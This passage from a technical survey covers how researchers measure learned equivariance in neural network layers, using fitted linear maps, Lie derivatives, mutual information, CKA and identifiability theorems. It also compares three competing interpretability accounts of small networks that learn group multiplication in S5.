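Balogh describes the edits as elements of a group, but the training uses only a list of sentence pairs. There is no known rule for how the activations should change when an edit changes a dose or adds a negation, so there is no counterpart to $M$ and no orbit to check for missing members.

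## Measuring learned equivariance layer by layer

A classifier that gives every photograph the same label as its mirror image has an invariant output, but its hidden layers need not follow any simple rule when the photograph is flipped. Feature families and the learned matrix $M$ of the previous section are useful only if the layers follow such a rule. Researchers have therefore measured the layers of trained networks and tried to prove when a symmetric output guarantees symmetric layers.

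### Fitting a map between activations

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, ran the first systematic test. Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations at some layer and $g$ a transformation of the image. They looked for one matrix $A_g$ and one vector $b_g$ such that, for every image,

$$\phi(gx) \approx A_g\,\phi(x) + b_g .$$

The test is informative only if the map is simple. If a layer discards no information, some map from $\phi(x)$ to $\phi(gx)$ always exists, because one could in principle recover the image from $\phi(x)$, transform it and run the network again.

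Even a linear map $A_g$ is hard to fit, because its number of entries is the square of the number of activations. Lenc and Vedaldi first tried HOG, a hand-designed image description that counts edge directions in small cells. Rotating an image by 180 degrees only permutes these counts. Ordinary least squares, fitting a million coefficients to 1,000 training images, failed to find the permutation. When they allowed only five non-zero coefficients per row, the error fell to zero.

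They then tested AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier. They transformed an image, used a fitted map to undo the effect on one layer's activations, and passed the result to the rest of the network. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet validation images that the network misclassified. For untransformed images, the error rate was 43%.

| Layer with the fitted map | Left-right flip | Upside-down flip | Quarter-turn |
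|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 75 | 75 |
| First | 43 | 43 | 44 |
| Third | 45 | 46 | 47 |
| Fifth | 44 | 51 | 53 |

Left-right flips need no correction because AlexNet is already nearly invariant to them. For the other two transformations, a linear map in the first layer repairs almost all the damage, and a map in the fifth layer repairs roughly 70–75% of it. The fitted maps also show which channels are invariant, because an invariant channel is best predicted by itself. In the fifth layer, 255 of 256 channels were approximately invariant to left-right flips, but only 47 to upside-down flips.

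The classification errors are weaker evidence of equivariance than they seem. From the third layer on, a map trained on the image labels classified better than one trained to reproduce the activations, but reproduced the activations less accurately. A map can therefore restore what the classifier needs without describing how the layer transforms. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) also criticises the method for handling only affine maps, requiring an optimisation run and producing results that are hard to interpret. Lenc and Vedaldi also fitted the map for each transformation separately, so their procedure did not make the maps combine as a group representation requires.

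### The Lie derivative

Eight years later, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues avoided the fitting by assuming the rule and measuring how badly a network breaks it. Their method, in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, applies to continuous transformations such as shifts and small rotations. Let $R_t$ rotate the input by an angle $t$, and let $S_t$ be the assumed rule for the output. Rotate the image, run the network $f$, and undo the rotation at the output:

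$$F_t(x) = S_t^{-1} f(R_t x).$$

If $f$ is equivariant, $F_t(x)$ does not depend on $t$. The Lie derivative is its rate of change at the start,

$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \frac{d}{dt} F_t(x)\Big|_{t=0}.$$

Although $\mathcal{L}f$ involves only tiny rotations, it also determines whether $f$ is equivariant under large ones. Rotations combine, so $F_{t+s}(x) = S_t^{-1}F_s(R_t x)$, and the rate of change of $F_t(x)$ at any angle $t$ is $S_t^{-1}(\mathcal{L}f)(R_t x)$. If $\mathcal{L}f$ is zero for every input, $F_t$ never changes and $f$ is equivariant at all angles. In practice, Gruver and colleagues average the squared length of $\mathcal{L}f(x)$ over a sample of images, divide by the number of outputs, and call the result the local equivariance error.

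Its main attraction is that it splits into one term per layer. Let $h$ be the first part of a network, $f$ the rest, and $T_t$ the assumed rule for the activations between them. Inserting $T_t T_t^{-1}$, which does nothing, gives

$$S_t^{-1} f\big(h(R_t x)\big) = S_t^{-1} f\big(T_t\,[\,T_t^{-1} h(R_t x)\,]\big).$$

The expression in square brackets is the first part with its own rotation undone. Differentiating at $t=0$ with the chain rule gives

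$$\mathcal{L}(f \circ h)(x) = (\mathcal{L}f)(h(x)) + J_f\,(\mathcal{L}h)(x),$$

where $J_f$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$ at $h(x)$. Applying this repeatedly to a network with layers $f_1, \dots, f_N$ gives

$$\mathcal{L}(\text{network}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} J_{N:i+1}\,\mathcal{L}f_i .$$

Each layer adds its own error, which the later layers then shrink or magnify.

The terms of this sum are vectors, so large errors in different layers can cancel and leave an invariant output. The hidden rule $T_t$ drops out of the total but not out of the individual terms, so a wrong guess at $T_t$ assigns errors to layers that have none. For image-like activations, Gruver and colleagues assume that each channel's map moves with the image while the channels keep their order. This is right for shifts but wrong for rotations of a feature family, which also reorder the channels.

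### Aliasing

Gruver and colleagues traced much of the error to aliasing, which is also why wagon wheels appear to turn backwards in films. A row of eight pixels cannot represent a wave with more than four cycles. A wave with five cycles has the same values at those pixels as a wave with three. Now shift the original image slightly to the right by a distance $b$. At the pixels, the brightness becomes

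$$\cos\!\big(2\pi\cdot 5(\tfrac{k}{8} - b)\big) = \cos\!\big(2\pi\cdot 3(\tfrac{k}{8} + \tfrac{5b}{3})\big), \qquad k = 0, \dots, 7,$$

so the three-cycle pattern moves to the left, and by more than $b$. The next layer receives a pattern that moved the wrong way. Gruver and colleagues prove that each wave's contribution to the squared shift error is proportional to the square of the gap between its true frequency and its apparent one. In this example the apparent frequency is $-3$, with the sign recording the reversed direction, and the gap is 8. Waves that the grid can represent contribute nothing.

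Downsampling causes aliasing by reducing the number of pixels. Nonlinearities such as ReLU also cause it, because they add sharp corners to smooth waves, and sharp corners contain high frequencies. Shifts by whole pixels do not reveal this aliasing, so earlier tests that used only these shifts missed it.

The layerwise analysis used 100 ImageNet test images. In convolutional networks, most of the shift error came from downsampling and nonlinearities. In vision transformers, the largest source was the step that cuts the image into patches, and the rest was spread across the other nonlinear operations. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the breakdown was nearly the same for rotation and scaling as for shifts, which supports aliasing as a shared cause.

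Gruver and colleagues also measured the outputs of 410 pretrained classifiers. More accurate models had lower shift error, and convolutional networks and transformers of equal accuracy did not differ significantly. Larger models, more data and better training recipes lowered the error more than a filter designed to prevent aliasing. These comparisons do not establish that equivariance causes accuracy, since scale and training could improve both. All the architectures were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and less still on medical images unlike anything in their training data. An analyst who measures equivariance on familiar images should therefore expect it to be weaker on unfamiliar ones.

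In *What affects learned equivariance in deep image recognition models?* (2023), Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert measured equivariance inside the network by matching individual feature maps across channels. They found that data augmentation, convolutional layers and smaller model capacity raised learned equivariance. The last finding seems to conflict with Gruver and colleagues' finding that larger models are more equivariant, but the two groups measured different things. A large network can contain many channels that have no transformed copy and still produce a consistent output.

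### Testing for consistency without knowing the rule

In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) measure a layer's equivariance without fitting the hidden rule $\rho(g)$ or assuming a particular one. Let $Y$ be the layer's activations on a random image and $Y'$ its activations on the transformed image. If the layer is equivariant, $Y' = \rho(g)Y$. Since $\rho(g)$ is invertible, $Y$ and $Y'$ then determine each other exactly.

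Mutual information, $I(Y;Y')$, measures how many bits of uncertainty about one variable disappear when we learn the other. Dividing by the average of the two entropies $H$, which measure the total uncertainty in each, gives a score between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{NMI}(Y, Y') = \frac{2\,I(Y;Y')}{H(Y) + H(Y')} .$$

A score below 1 for any transformation rules out exact equivariance, whatever the rule. A score of 1 shows only that the two sets of activations correspond one to one, and that correspondence could be arbitrary. A layer that discards no information always scores 1, even with random weights.

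Schlesinger and colleagues tried this on all 65,536 images of 4×4 pixels with two brightness levels, after coarsening the filter outputs. The Laplacian filter, which is unchanged by a quarter-turn, scored 1 at every rotation. The Sobel filter, which measures brightness changes from left to right, scored 0.195 after quarter-turns and 1 after a half-turn. A half-turn flips the sign of the Sobel output, and the score detected this regularity without anyone having specified it.

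This method fails on real activations. If every output value occurs only once, each value has exactly one partner, even after random shuffling. With unfiltered images, Schlesinger and colleagues measured 16 bits of mutual information for both the true pairs and the shuffled ones, so the score could not be used to tell a rule from noise.

For real networks they use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares similarities between images. Let $y_i$ be the activations on image $i$, after subtracting the average over all images, and let $K_{ij} = y_i \cdot y_j$. Let $K'$ be the same table for the transformed images. Then

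$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} K'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}'^2}} .$$

If $\rho(g)$ is orthogonal, it preserves all these inner products, so CKA is 1. For example, if the four edge detectors have activations $(8,4,0,0)$ on one image and $(0,3,0,0)$ on another, the inner product is 12. A quarter-turn changes the activations to $(0,8,4,0)$ and $(0,0,3,0)$, and their inner product is still 12.

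A CKA below 1 therefore rules out only equivariance under an orthogonal rule. If one detector in a family fires twice as strongly as the others, the layer can be exactly equivariant and still score below 1. In an extreme case, Schlesinger and colleagues scrambled the labels of an equivariant filter's outputs without losing any information, and CKA fell to 0.04 while mutual information stayed at its maximum. There are always coordinates in which a finite group acts orthogonally, but a trained network may not use them, and it is hard to check whether it does, even approximately.

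One experiment on point clouds compared CKA with a version of the Lie derivative that divides the rate of change by the length of the activations. For both measures, a lower value should mean more equivariance.

| Network | 1 − CKA | Relative Lie derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in rotation equivariance | 0.000 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary, trained on rotated copies | 0.009 | 0.37 |
| Ordinary, trained without them | 0.042 | 0.64 |
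| Ordinary, untrained | 0.460 | 0.25 |

The Lie derivative ranks the exactly equivariant network last because it is computed with the wrong rule for how hidden activations transform. Suppose a network encodes an arrow, $(8,4)$, that turns with the input. If we wrongly expect the arrow to stay fixed, its rate of change per radian is $(-4,8)$. That vector is as long as the arrow, so the relative error is 1, close to the score in the table. The untrained network comes first because its activations hardly respond to the input.

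CKA can miss equivariance errors caused by aliasing. Schlesinger and colleagues rotated images of digits by about 115 degrees and reduced the resolution of a steerable network's feature map. The direct equivariance error, which they could calculate because the architecture specifies the transformation rule, rose from 0.134 to 0.217. CKA barely changed, going from 0.9994 to 0.9995, because aliasing changed every activation slightly but left the similarities between images almost intact. A high CKA is therefore poor evidence that a layer follows its transformation rule precisely.

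They also trained several kinds of ordinary networks on image recognition, colourisation, fluid flow and mechanical stress, with ten random seeds each. Training on rotated copies raised CKA in the last layer on most tasks, but not on colourisation. They suggest that colourisation depends more on texture than on position, but they did not test this separately. The differences are more trustworthy than the absolute scores because the networks within each comparison share an architecture.

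### When a symmetric output forces symmetric layers

Measurements can show that particular networks have equivariant layers, but not whether every equivariant network must have them. A network is layerwise equivariant if one can choose a group representation for every hidden layer so that each layer, including its nonlinearity, satisfies the equivariance equation. Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, show that a network can be equivariant from input to output without being layerwise equivariant.

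The simplest exceptions involve idle neurons. Suppose two hidden neurons receive $x_1 + x_2$ and $2x_1 + 3x_2$, and the output is $-2$ times the first neuron's activation, so the second neuron is idle. Swapping $x_1$ and $x_2$ never changes the output. But the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ give the hidden neurons totals of $(1,2)$ and $(1,3)$, and no reordering of the neurons turns one into the other. This exception is easy to repair, since setting the idle neuron's weights to zero makes the layer symmetric without affecting the output.

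Patterns that always appear alongside their mirror images are a harder case. Elephant skin, for example, has wrinkles in many directions, so a network that detects wrinkles in only one direction can classify every elephant photograph and its mirror image identically. The network is invariant on those photographs without having a mirrored detector, and an analyst who predicted one from the output would not find it. Bökman and Kahl point out that a small network may do better this way, because it can use its limited neurons to detect more textures instead of mirrored copies.

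They also prove some positive results. If a matrix $A$ acts on the inputs of a ReLU layer and a matrix $B$ on its outputs, equivariance requires

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax) = B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \quad \text{for all } x .$$

For invertible matrices this forces $A = B$, with exactly one positive number in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. A row cannot contain two positive numbers because, for example, applying the row $(1,1)$ to the input $(1,-1)$ gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-1) = 0$ on the left side but $\mathrm{ReLU}(1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 1$ on the right. So a transformation can only reorder and rescale the neurons of a layerwise equivariant ReLU network. This helps explain why InceptionV1 has families of rotated neurons. Bökman and Kahl prove that an equivariant output does imply layerwise equivariance for two-layer networks whose weight matrices are square and invertible, though few practical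 networks meet that condition.

To test real networks, they flipped every filter of a trained classifier left to right, reordered the channels to match the original as closely as possible, and averaged the resulting weights with the original ones. If the network consists of symmetric filters and mirrored pairs, the averaged network is the same as the original. They call the averaged network's relative loss of accuracy the barrier. The invariance error in the table is the average change in the output when an image is flipped, relative to the output's length.

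| Network and training | Invariance error | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| VGG11, flipped copies | 0.28 | 4.0% |
| VGG11, penalty for inconsistent outputs | 0.06 | 0.2% |
| ResNet-50, older standard recipe | 0.23 | 3.8% |
| ResNet-50, same with penalty | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised (Moco-v3) | 0.16 | 8.1% |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised (DINO) | 0.17 | 16.6% |

The penalty made both outputs and layers nearly symmetric, which is good evidence that the two often occur together. Flipped copies alone did much less for VGG11, whose barrier of 4.0% was only slightly below the 5.1% for averaging two separately trained networks. The difference was larger for ResNet-50, at 2.9 percentage points of accuracy compared with about 20 for separate networks.

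The outputs of the self-supervised networks, which learned from images without labels, changed less under a flip than those of the network trained with the older standard recipe, but their barriers were much higher. This could be partly because the matching method failed to find the best reordering, since it makes mistakes even on networks with built-in mirrored pairs. Still, ranking these networks by the invariance of their outputs would give the wrong order for the equivariance of their layers.

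### What identifiability adds

Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove a much more general result in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*. They assume identifiability, which means that two sets of weights compute the same function only if they differ by a symmetry of the hidden layers, such as a reordering of neurons, and that this symmetry is unique.

Leaving out biases, the argument runs as follows. Take a network with $f(\rho_{\text{in}}(g)x) = \rho_{\text{out}}(g)f(x)$. Replace its first weight matrix $W_1$ with $W_1\rho_{\text{in}}(g)$ and its last, $W_L$, with $\rho_{\text{out}}(g)^{-1}W_L$. The new network computes

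$$\rho_{\text{out}}(g)^{-1} f(\rho_{\text{in}}(g)x) = f(x),$$

the same function as before. By identifiability, the new weights differ from the old ones only by hidden symmetries $k_1(g), k_2(g), \dots$, which gives

$$W_1\,\rho_{\text{in}}(g) = k_1(g)\,W_1, \qquad W_2\,k_1(g) = k_2(g)\,W_2,$$

and so on through the network. These are the constraints that a designer would impose to build the symmetry in. Applying $h$ and $g$ in turn gives $k_1(g)k_1(h)W_1$, while applying $gh$ at once gives $k_1(gh)W_1$. The hidden symmetry is unique, so $k_1(gh) = k_1(g)k_1(h)$, and the matrices form a group representation.

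Idle and duplicate neurons violate identifiability, because one can change their weights without changing the function. Shahverdi and colleagues therefore require only that the network's weights come from a smaller identifiable network, with any extra neurons either switched off completely or duplicates of others. Under that condition, the theorem applies to the network's actual layers.

Other weights, such as those with the idle neuron above, can at best be replaced by different weights that compute the same function and have equivariant layers. Shahverdi and colleagues conjecture that such replacements exist for a broad class of activation functions. Earlier proofs establish the conjecture for tanh and for some sigmoid-like and polynomial functions. It remains open for deep ReLU networks and for deep networks with standard softmax attention, and the theory does not cover skip connections,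 so the proven results do not apply to most of the networks that interpretability researchers study.

ReLU makes equivariance difficult to measure layer by layer, partly because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x$, so a pair of neurons can carry a number past the nonlinearity unchanged. Applying ReLU to the arrow $(8,4)$ and to its negative gives $(8,4,0,0)$. Turning the arrow by 45 degrees changes this to about $(2.8, 8.5, 0, 0)$, and no fixed rule for reordering or rescaling the activations reproduces the effect of the turn for every arrow. Yet the next linear layer can recover the turned arrow exactly by subtracting the last two activations from the first two.

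GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, satisfies the same identity, and a small experiment shows the effect. Shahverdi and colleagues trained four-layer networks to reproduce CIFAR-10 images, with a penalty for inconsistent outputs under left-right mirroring. They fitted a linear map between the activations on original and mirrored inputs. With tanh after the first layer, the median relative error was 0.03. With GELU it was 0.40, falling to 0.11 after the second linear layer. An analyst who tested only the first layer's activations would wrongly conclude that the GELU network had lost the symmetry. As the theorem predicts, the tanh network's filters were either symmetric or came in pairs, in which one filter was the mirror image of the other or the negative of that mirror image.

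Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that *some* group action exists on each hidden layer. A layer of 64 neurons could respond to mirroring by swapping 32 pairs, by swapping one pair and leaving 62 neurons fixed, or by not changing at all. The theorem therefore doesn't determine how many feature families there are or what they detect. If it guarantees equivariant layers only for an equivalent set of weights, the layers of the network under study may not be equivariant. The theorem also assumes that the network's output is exactly equivariant on all inputs. After training, the output is usually only nearly equivariant, and the theorem gives no bound on how irregular the layers can then be.

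### Equivariant averages of networks that are not equivariant

Ensembles show how large that last gap can be. An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks that start from different random weights. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, proved that when the networks are infinitely wide and train on all transformed copies of the data, the average output over random starting weights is exactly equivariant, even if the individual networks are not. This holds at every stage of training and for every input, including inputs unlike the training data.

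*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the result to networks of finite width and gives a simpler explanation. For every choice of starting weights, there is an equally likely choice with all the filters mirrored. If the training data contain every image and its mirror image equally often, the two versions remain equally likely throughout training. Suppose one trained network gives a photograph a score of 0.9 and the mirrored photograph 0.5. The network with mirrored filters gives them 0.5 and 0.9, so the two networks average 0.7 on both photographs. The proof requires that mirroring the filters of any network produces another network the architecture allows, which excludes filters with a lopsided shape.

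The average is equivariant even before training starts, when none of the networks has learned anything.

Real ensembles are finite, so their equivariance is approximate. Gerken and Kessel trained networks to predict the energy of a 5×5 grid of magnetic spins, which stays the same when the grid is rotated by a quarter-turn. On inputs far from the training data, the predictions of single networks varied across the four rotations by 82% of a typical energy, while those of large ensembles of wide networks varied by 0.8%. They also trained networks on clothing images at 16 rotations and tested them on handwritten digits. On average, a single network gave 12.8 of a digit's 16 rotations the same label as the original, and an ensemble of 100 networks gave 15.2 the same label. A network with built-in equivariance averaged 15.1 rather than 16 because rotating a pixel grid by such angles is inexact.

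An ensemble of 100 networks can be treated as one large network with its members running in parallel. Its output is about as invariant as that of a network with built-in symmetry. The members started from independent random weights, so it is very unlikely that any of them is a mirrored copy of another. Their errors mostly cancel in the average, so the output can be nearly invariant without any matching structure between members. The layerwise theorem does not rule this out, since it requires exact equivariance. An ordinary network could also, on a smaller scale, have many irregular features whose errors cancel at the output.

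## Small networks that learn to multiply group elements

Rotation symmetry is only a small part of image classification, but researchers have also trained small networks on a task defined entirely by a group. The network receives two elements $x$ and $y$ of a finite group and must output their product $xy$. Mathematicians understand these groups completely, so the networks are a good test of how much a known symmetry can help an analyst understand a network. Three teams studied nearly identical networks and reached three different explanations.

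### The task and the network

The network receives $x$ and $y$ as arbitrary labels that don't indicate how the elements combine. The most studied case is $S_5$, the group of the 120 ways to reorder five objects. Its multiplication table has $120^2 = 14{,}400$ entries. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained networks on 40% of the table and tested them on all of it. Such networks usually memorise the training pairs first and become accurate on the rest only much later, a delay called grokking.

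There is one hidden layer. For every possible answer $z$, the network computes a score

$$f(z \mid x, y) = \beta(z) + \sum_i u_i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\,l_i(x) + r_i(y)\,\big],$$

and its answer is the $z$ with the highest score. Neuron $i$ amounts to three lists with one number per group element: $l_i$ for the left input, $r_i$ for the right input, and $u_i$ for the neuron's effect on each answer's score. The bias $\beta$ is one more list. To explain the network is to explain these lists.

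The task is equivariant in each input separately. Multiplying $x$ by $g$ on the left changes the correct answer from $xy$ to $gxy$, and multiplying $y$ by $h$ on the right changes it to $xyh$.

### Sines and cosines for modular addition

In the cyclic group $C_n$, the elements are the numbers from 0 to $n-1$, and the "product" of $x$ and $y$ is the remainder of $x + y$ after division by $n$. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, build on an earlier study of $C_{113}$, in which the network had learned the features $\cos(2\pi k x/n)$ and $\sin(2\pi k x/n)$ for a few frequencies $k$. Its scores were close to a sum of terms

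$$2\cos\!\big(2\pi k\,(x + y - z)/n\big),$$

each of which is largest when $z$ is the correct answer. For example, in $C_5$ the sum of 3 and 4 is 2, and the two frequencies give these scores:

| Answer $z$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −1.62 | 0.62 | 2 | 0.62 | −1.62 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.62 | −1.62 | 2 | −1.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1 | −1 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Sum with the factors explained below | −1.12 | 0 | 2.24 | 0 | −1.12 |

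A single frequency already gives the correct answer the highest score, but the margin over the next-best answers is small, and in $C_{113}$ it would be tiny. Adding frequencies widens the margin because their scores all peak together only at the correct answer.

The network still has to get from separate waves in $x$ and $y$ to a wave in $x+y$. Write $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for the angles of $x$, $y$ and $z$ at some frequency (this $\beta$ is not the bias). Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs' waves with a common phase $\varphi$:

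$$\cos(\alpha+\varphi) + \cos(\beta+\varphi) = 2\cos\!\big(\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\big)\cos\!\big(\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}+\varphi\big).$$

The sum $\alpha+\beta$ now appears, but halved. ReLU can double it, because a rectified wave contains a component at twice the original frequency. If many neurons with evenly spread phases each have output weights $\cos(\gamma + 2\varphi)$, their total is close to an integral over $\varphi$, which is proportional to

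$$\big|\cos\!\big(\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\big)\big|\,\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma).$$

The second factor is the desired score. The first is an unwanted side effect that nearly vanishes when $x$ and $y$ lie on opposite sides of the circle. Wu and colleagues note that the network therefore needs several frequencies, so that some can compensate when this factor is small for others. For 3 and 4 in $C_5$, the first factor is 0.81 at frequency 1 and 0.31 at frequency 2, and the correct answer still scores highest.

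### Irrep matrices and a trace

These sines and cosines are the entries of the 2×2 rotation matrices that form the irreps of $C_n$ over the real numbers. Chughtai and colleagues therefore proposed a method that would work for any finite group and any of its irreps $\rho$. The network converts $x$ and $y$ to the matrices $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(xy)$, and gives answer $z$ the score

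$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(xy)\,\rho(z^{-1})\big) = \mathrm{tr}\,\rho(xyz^{-1}),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The matrices $\rho(g)$ can be taken to be orthogonal, and an orthogonal matrix has its largest possible trace when it is the identity. The score therefore peaks at $z = xy$. For a rotation by $\theta$ the trace is $2\cos\theta$, which gives back the formula for modular addition.

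$S_5$ has seven irreps. The trivial irrep maps every permutation to 1. The sign irrep maps a permutation to 1 if it takes an even number of swaps and to −1 if it takes an odd number. The others have dimensions 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. In their main $S_5$ network, Chughtai and colleagues found only the sign irrep and one of the four-dimensional irreps, called the standard irrep. A combination of the traces of these two irreps explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and replacing the scores with that combination cut the test loss by 70%. Of the 128 neurons, 7 belonged to the sign irrep, 119 belonged to the standard irrep, and 2 never fired. Removing the $\rho(xy)$ directions of the standard irrep from the activations raised the loss from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to 7.55, which is worse than giving all 120 answers equal scores.

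This is good evidence that irreps organise the network, but weaker evidence that the middle step multiplies matrices. The entries of $\rho(xy)$ can be read from the hidden layer, but Chughtai and colleagues do not explain how ReLU neurons produce them for irreps of more than one dimension.

### Neurons that are constant on cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on $S_5$ and on $S_6$, the permutations of six objects, and found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign irrep. They noticed that most neurons' inputs took only a few distinct values.

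A subgroup $H$ is a subset of the group that is itself a group, such as the 24 permutations in $S_5$ that leave 5 in place. A left coset $gH$ consists of the products $gh$ for all $h$ in $H$, and a right coset $Hg$ consists of the products $hg$. If $xy$ means "apply $y$, then $x$", the left cosets of this subgroup divide $S_5$ into five sets of 24 permutations according to where each permutation sends 5. The right cosets of the subgroup that leaves 1 in place sort permutations by which number they send to 1.

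Stander and colleagues illustrate their account with a neuron whose values depend only on these cosets:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $l(x)$ if $x$ sends this number to 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| $r(y)$ if $y$ sends 5 to this number | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If $y$ sends 5 to 3 and $x$ sends 3 to 1, then $xy$ sends 5 to 1, and the neuron's input is $0 + 0 = 0$. The two values also cancel whenever both fall in the same column. If they fall in different columns, $xy$ sends 5 somewhere other than 1, and the input is not zero. ReLU outputs zero when the input is negative, but a second neuron with all signs reversed is active in those cases. If either neuron is active, $xy$ does not send 5 to 1. Neurons for all 25 combinations of starting number and destination are enough to identify the product.

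To check how common such neurons are, Stander and colleagues measured how much a neuron's input $q$ from $x$ or $y$ varies within the cosets of a subgroup $H$, compared with its variance over the whole group:

$$C_H(q) = \frac{\sum_{gH} \mathrm{Var}[\,q \text{ on } gH\,]}{\mathrm{Var}[\,q\,]} .$$

The numerator is a sum rather than an average, so a random list would score roughly the number of cosets, and a score below 1 is unlikely by chance. They searched all 156 subgroups of $S_5$ and all 1,455 of $S_6$. Across 228 trained networks, over 99.2% of neurons scored below 1 for some subgroup, and most of those scored below $10^{-6}$. Removing the remaining neurons did not change the accuracy of 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks. They also tested the account by intervening on the weights and activations, which the next section compares with proofs of accuracy.

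Stander and colleagues argue that cosets also explain the earlier evidence. A list that is constant on cosets is built from only a few irreps, and counting the cosets that $xy$ and $z$ share gives scores that correlate with the traces. But the concentration on cosets does not follow from multiplying irrep matrices.

But the coset account doesn't specify which values a network should use or how different neurons' values should be related. Wu and colleagues point out that many choices of values cancel in the right places. In the table above, any five distinct numbers would work as well as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The account also gives little detail about the output weights $u_i$, except that they are smaller on the coset than elsewhere.

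### Vectors that an irrep permutes

Wu and colleagues found the missing structure by asking which combinations of an irrep's entries each neuron uses. Their explanation is based on a $\rho$-set, their name for a finite set of vectors that the matrices $\rho(g)$ permute.

The standard irrep of $S_5$ has a simple one. Start with the five coordinate vectors of five-dimensional space, which a permutation reorders. The vector $(1,1,1,1,1)$ never changes, so this group representation is not irreducible. Subtracting the average from each coordinate vector gives

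$$b_1 = (0.8, -0.2, -0.2, -0.2, -0.2), \quad \dots, \quad b_5 = (-0.2, -0.2, -0.2, -0.2, 0.8).$$

These five vectors lie in the four-dimensional space of lists that sum to zero, where the permutations act by the standard irrep. A permutation that sends 1 to 3 takes $b_1$ to $b_3$. The vectors are evenly spaced, like the corners of a tetrahedron, but in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues found a tetrahedron in the weights of networks trained on $S_4$ and an icosahedron in those trained on $A_5$, the group of 60 even permutations of five objects.

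Let $B$ be a $\rho$-set and $a$ a fixed vector in the same space. The proposed circuit has one neuron for each ordered pair $(b, b')$ of vectors from $B$, with weights

$$l(x) = b^{\top}\rho(x)\,a, \qquad r(y) = -a^{\top}\rho(y)\,b', \qquad u(z) = -b^{\top}\rho(z)\,b' .$$

Adding up the neurons gives

$$f(z \mid x,y) = -\sum_{b,\,b' \in B} b^{\top}\rho(z)\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\,b^{\top}\rho(x)\,a - a^{\top}\rho(y)\,b'\,\big].$$

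As it stands, the formula depends on $x$, $y$ and $z$ in three separate places. Now define $c = \rho(x^{-1})\,b$ and $c' = \rho(y)\,b'$. Since $\rho(x)$ is orthogonal, $b^{\top}\rho(x)\,a = c^{\top}a$, and the expression inside the ReLU becomes $a^{\top}(c - c')$. Substituting $b = \rho(x)\,c$ and $b' = \rho(y^{-1})\,c'$ into the output weight gives

$$b^{\top}\rho(z)\,b' = c^{\top}\rho(x^{-1})\,\rho(z)\,\rho(y^{-1})\,c' = c^{\top}\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,c' .$$

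As $b$ and $b'$ run through $B$, so do $c$ and $c'$, because the matrices only reorder the set. The sum is therefore

$$f(z \mid x,y) = -\sum_{c,\,c' \in B} c^{\top}\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,c'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\,a^{\top}(c - c')\,\big].$$

The score depends only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, which is the identity exactly when $z = xy$. Replacing $x$ with $gx$ and $y$ with $yh$ therefore moves the score of $z$ to $gzh$, so $f(z \mid gx, yh) = f(g^{-1}zh^{-1} \mid x, y)$. The network is equivariant in both inputs, although its architecture does not enforce this.

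For $S_5$, take $a = (4, 2, 0, -2, -4)$. The neuron for $(b_1, b_5)$ then has the values in the coset table, whose five numbers are the coordinates of $a$. Its output weight is −0.8 for permutations that send 5 to 1 and 0.2 for all others. For each of the 14,400 inputs, summing over the 25 neurons gives the correct answer a score of 8, the nearest wrong answers 6 and the worst −4. The correct answer scores highest because the inputs to the neurons that would lower its score cancel to zero. Wu and colleagues prove that, for this irrep, no choice of $a$ gives a wrong answer a higher score than the correct one. If two coordinates of $a$ are equal, though, a wrong answer can tie with the correct one.

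The sets may be finite because the network uses ReLU. Bökman and Kahl's result from the previous section implies that a transformation can only reorder and rescale the neurons of a layerwise equivariant ReLU network. A $\rho$-set meets that requirement because multiplying $x$ or $y$ by a group element moves activations from one neuron to another. The 25 neurons are a feature family in the same sense as InceptionV1's curve detectors.

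### What the third account adds

The $\rho$-set account implies both earlier observations. Each list $l(x) = b^{\top}\rho(x)\,a$ is a weighted sum of the entries of a single irrep, as Chughtai and colleagues found. It is also constant on cosets, because it depends on $x$ only through the vector $\rho(x^{-1})\,b$, and the permutations that produce the same vector form a coset of the subgroup that leaves $b$ fixed.

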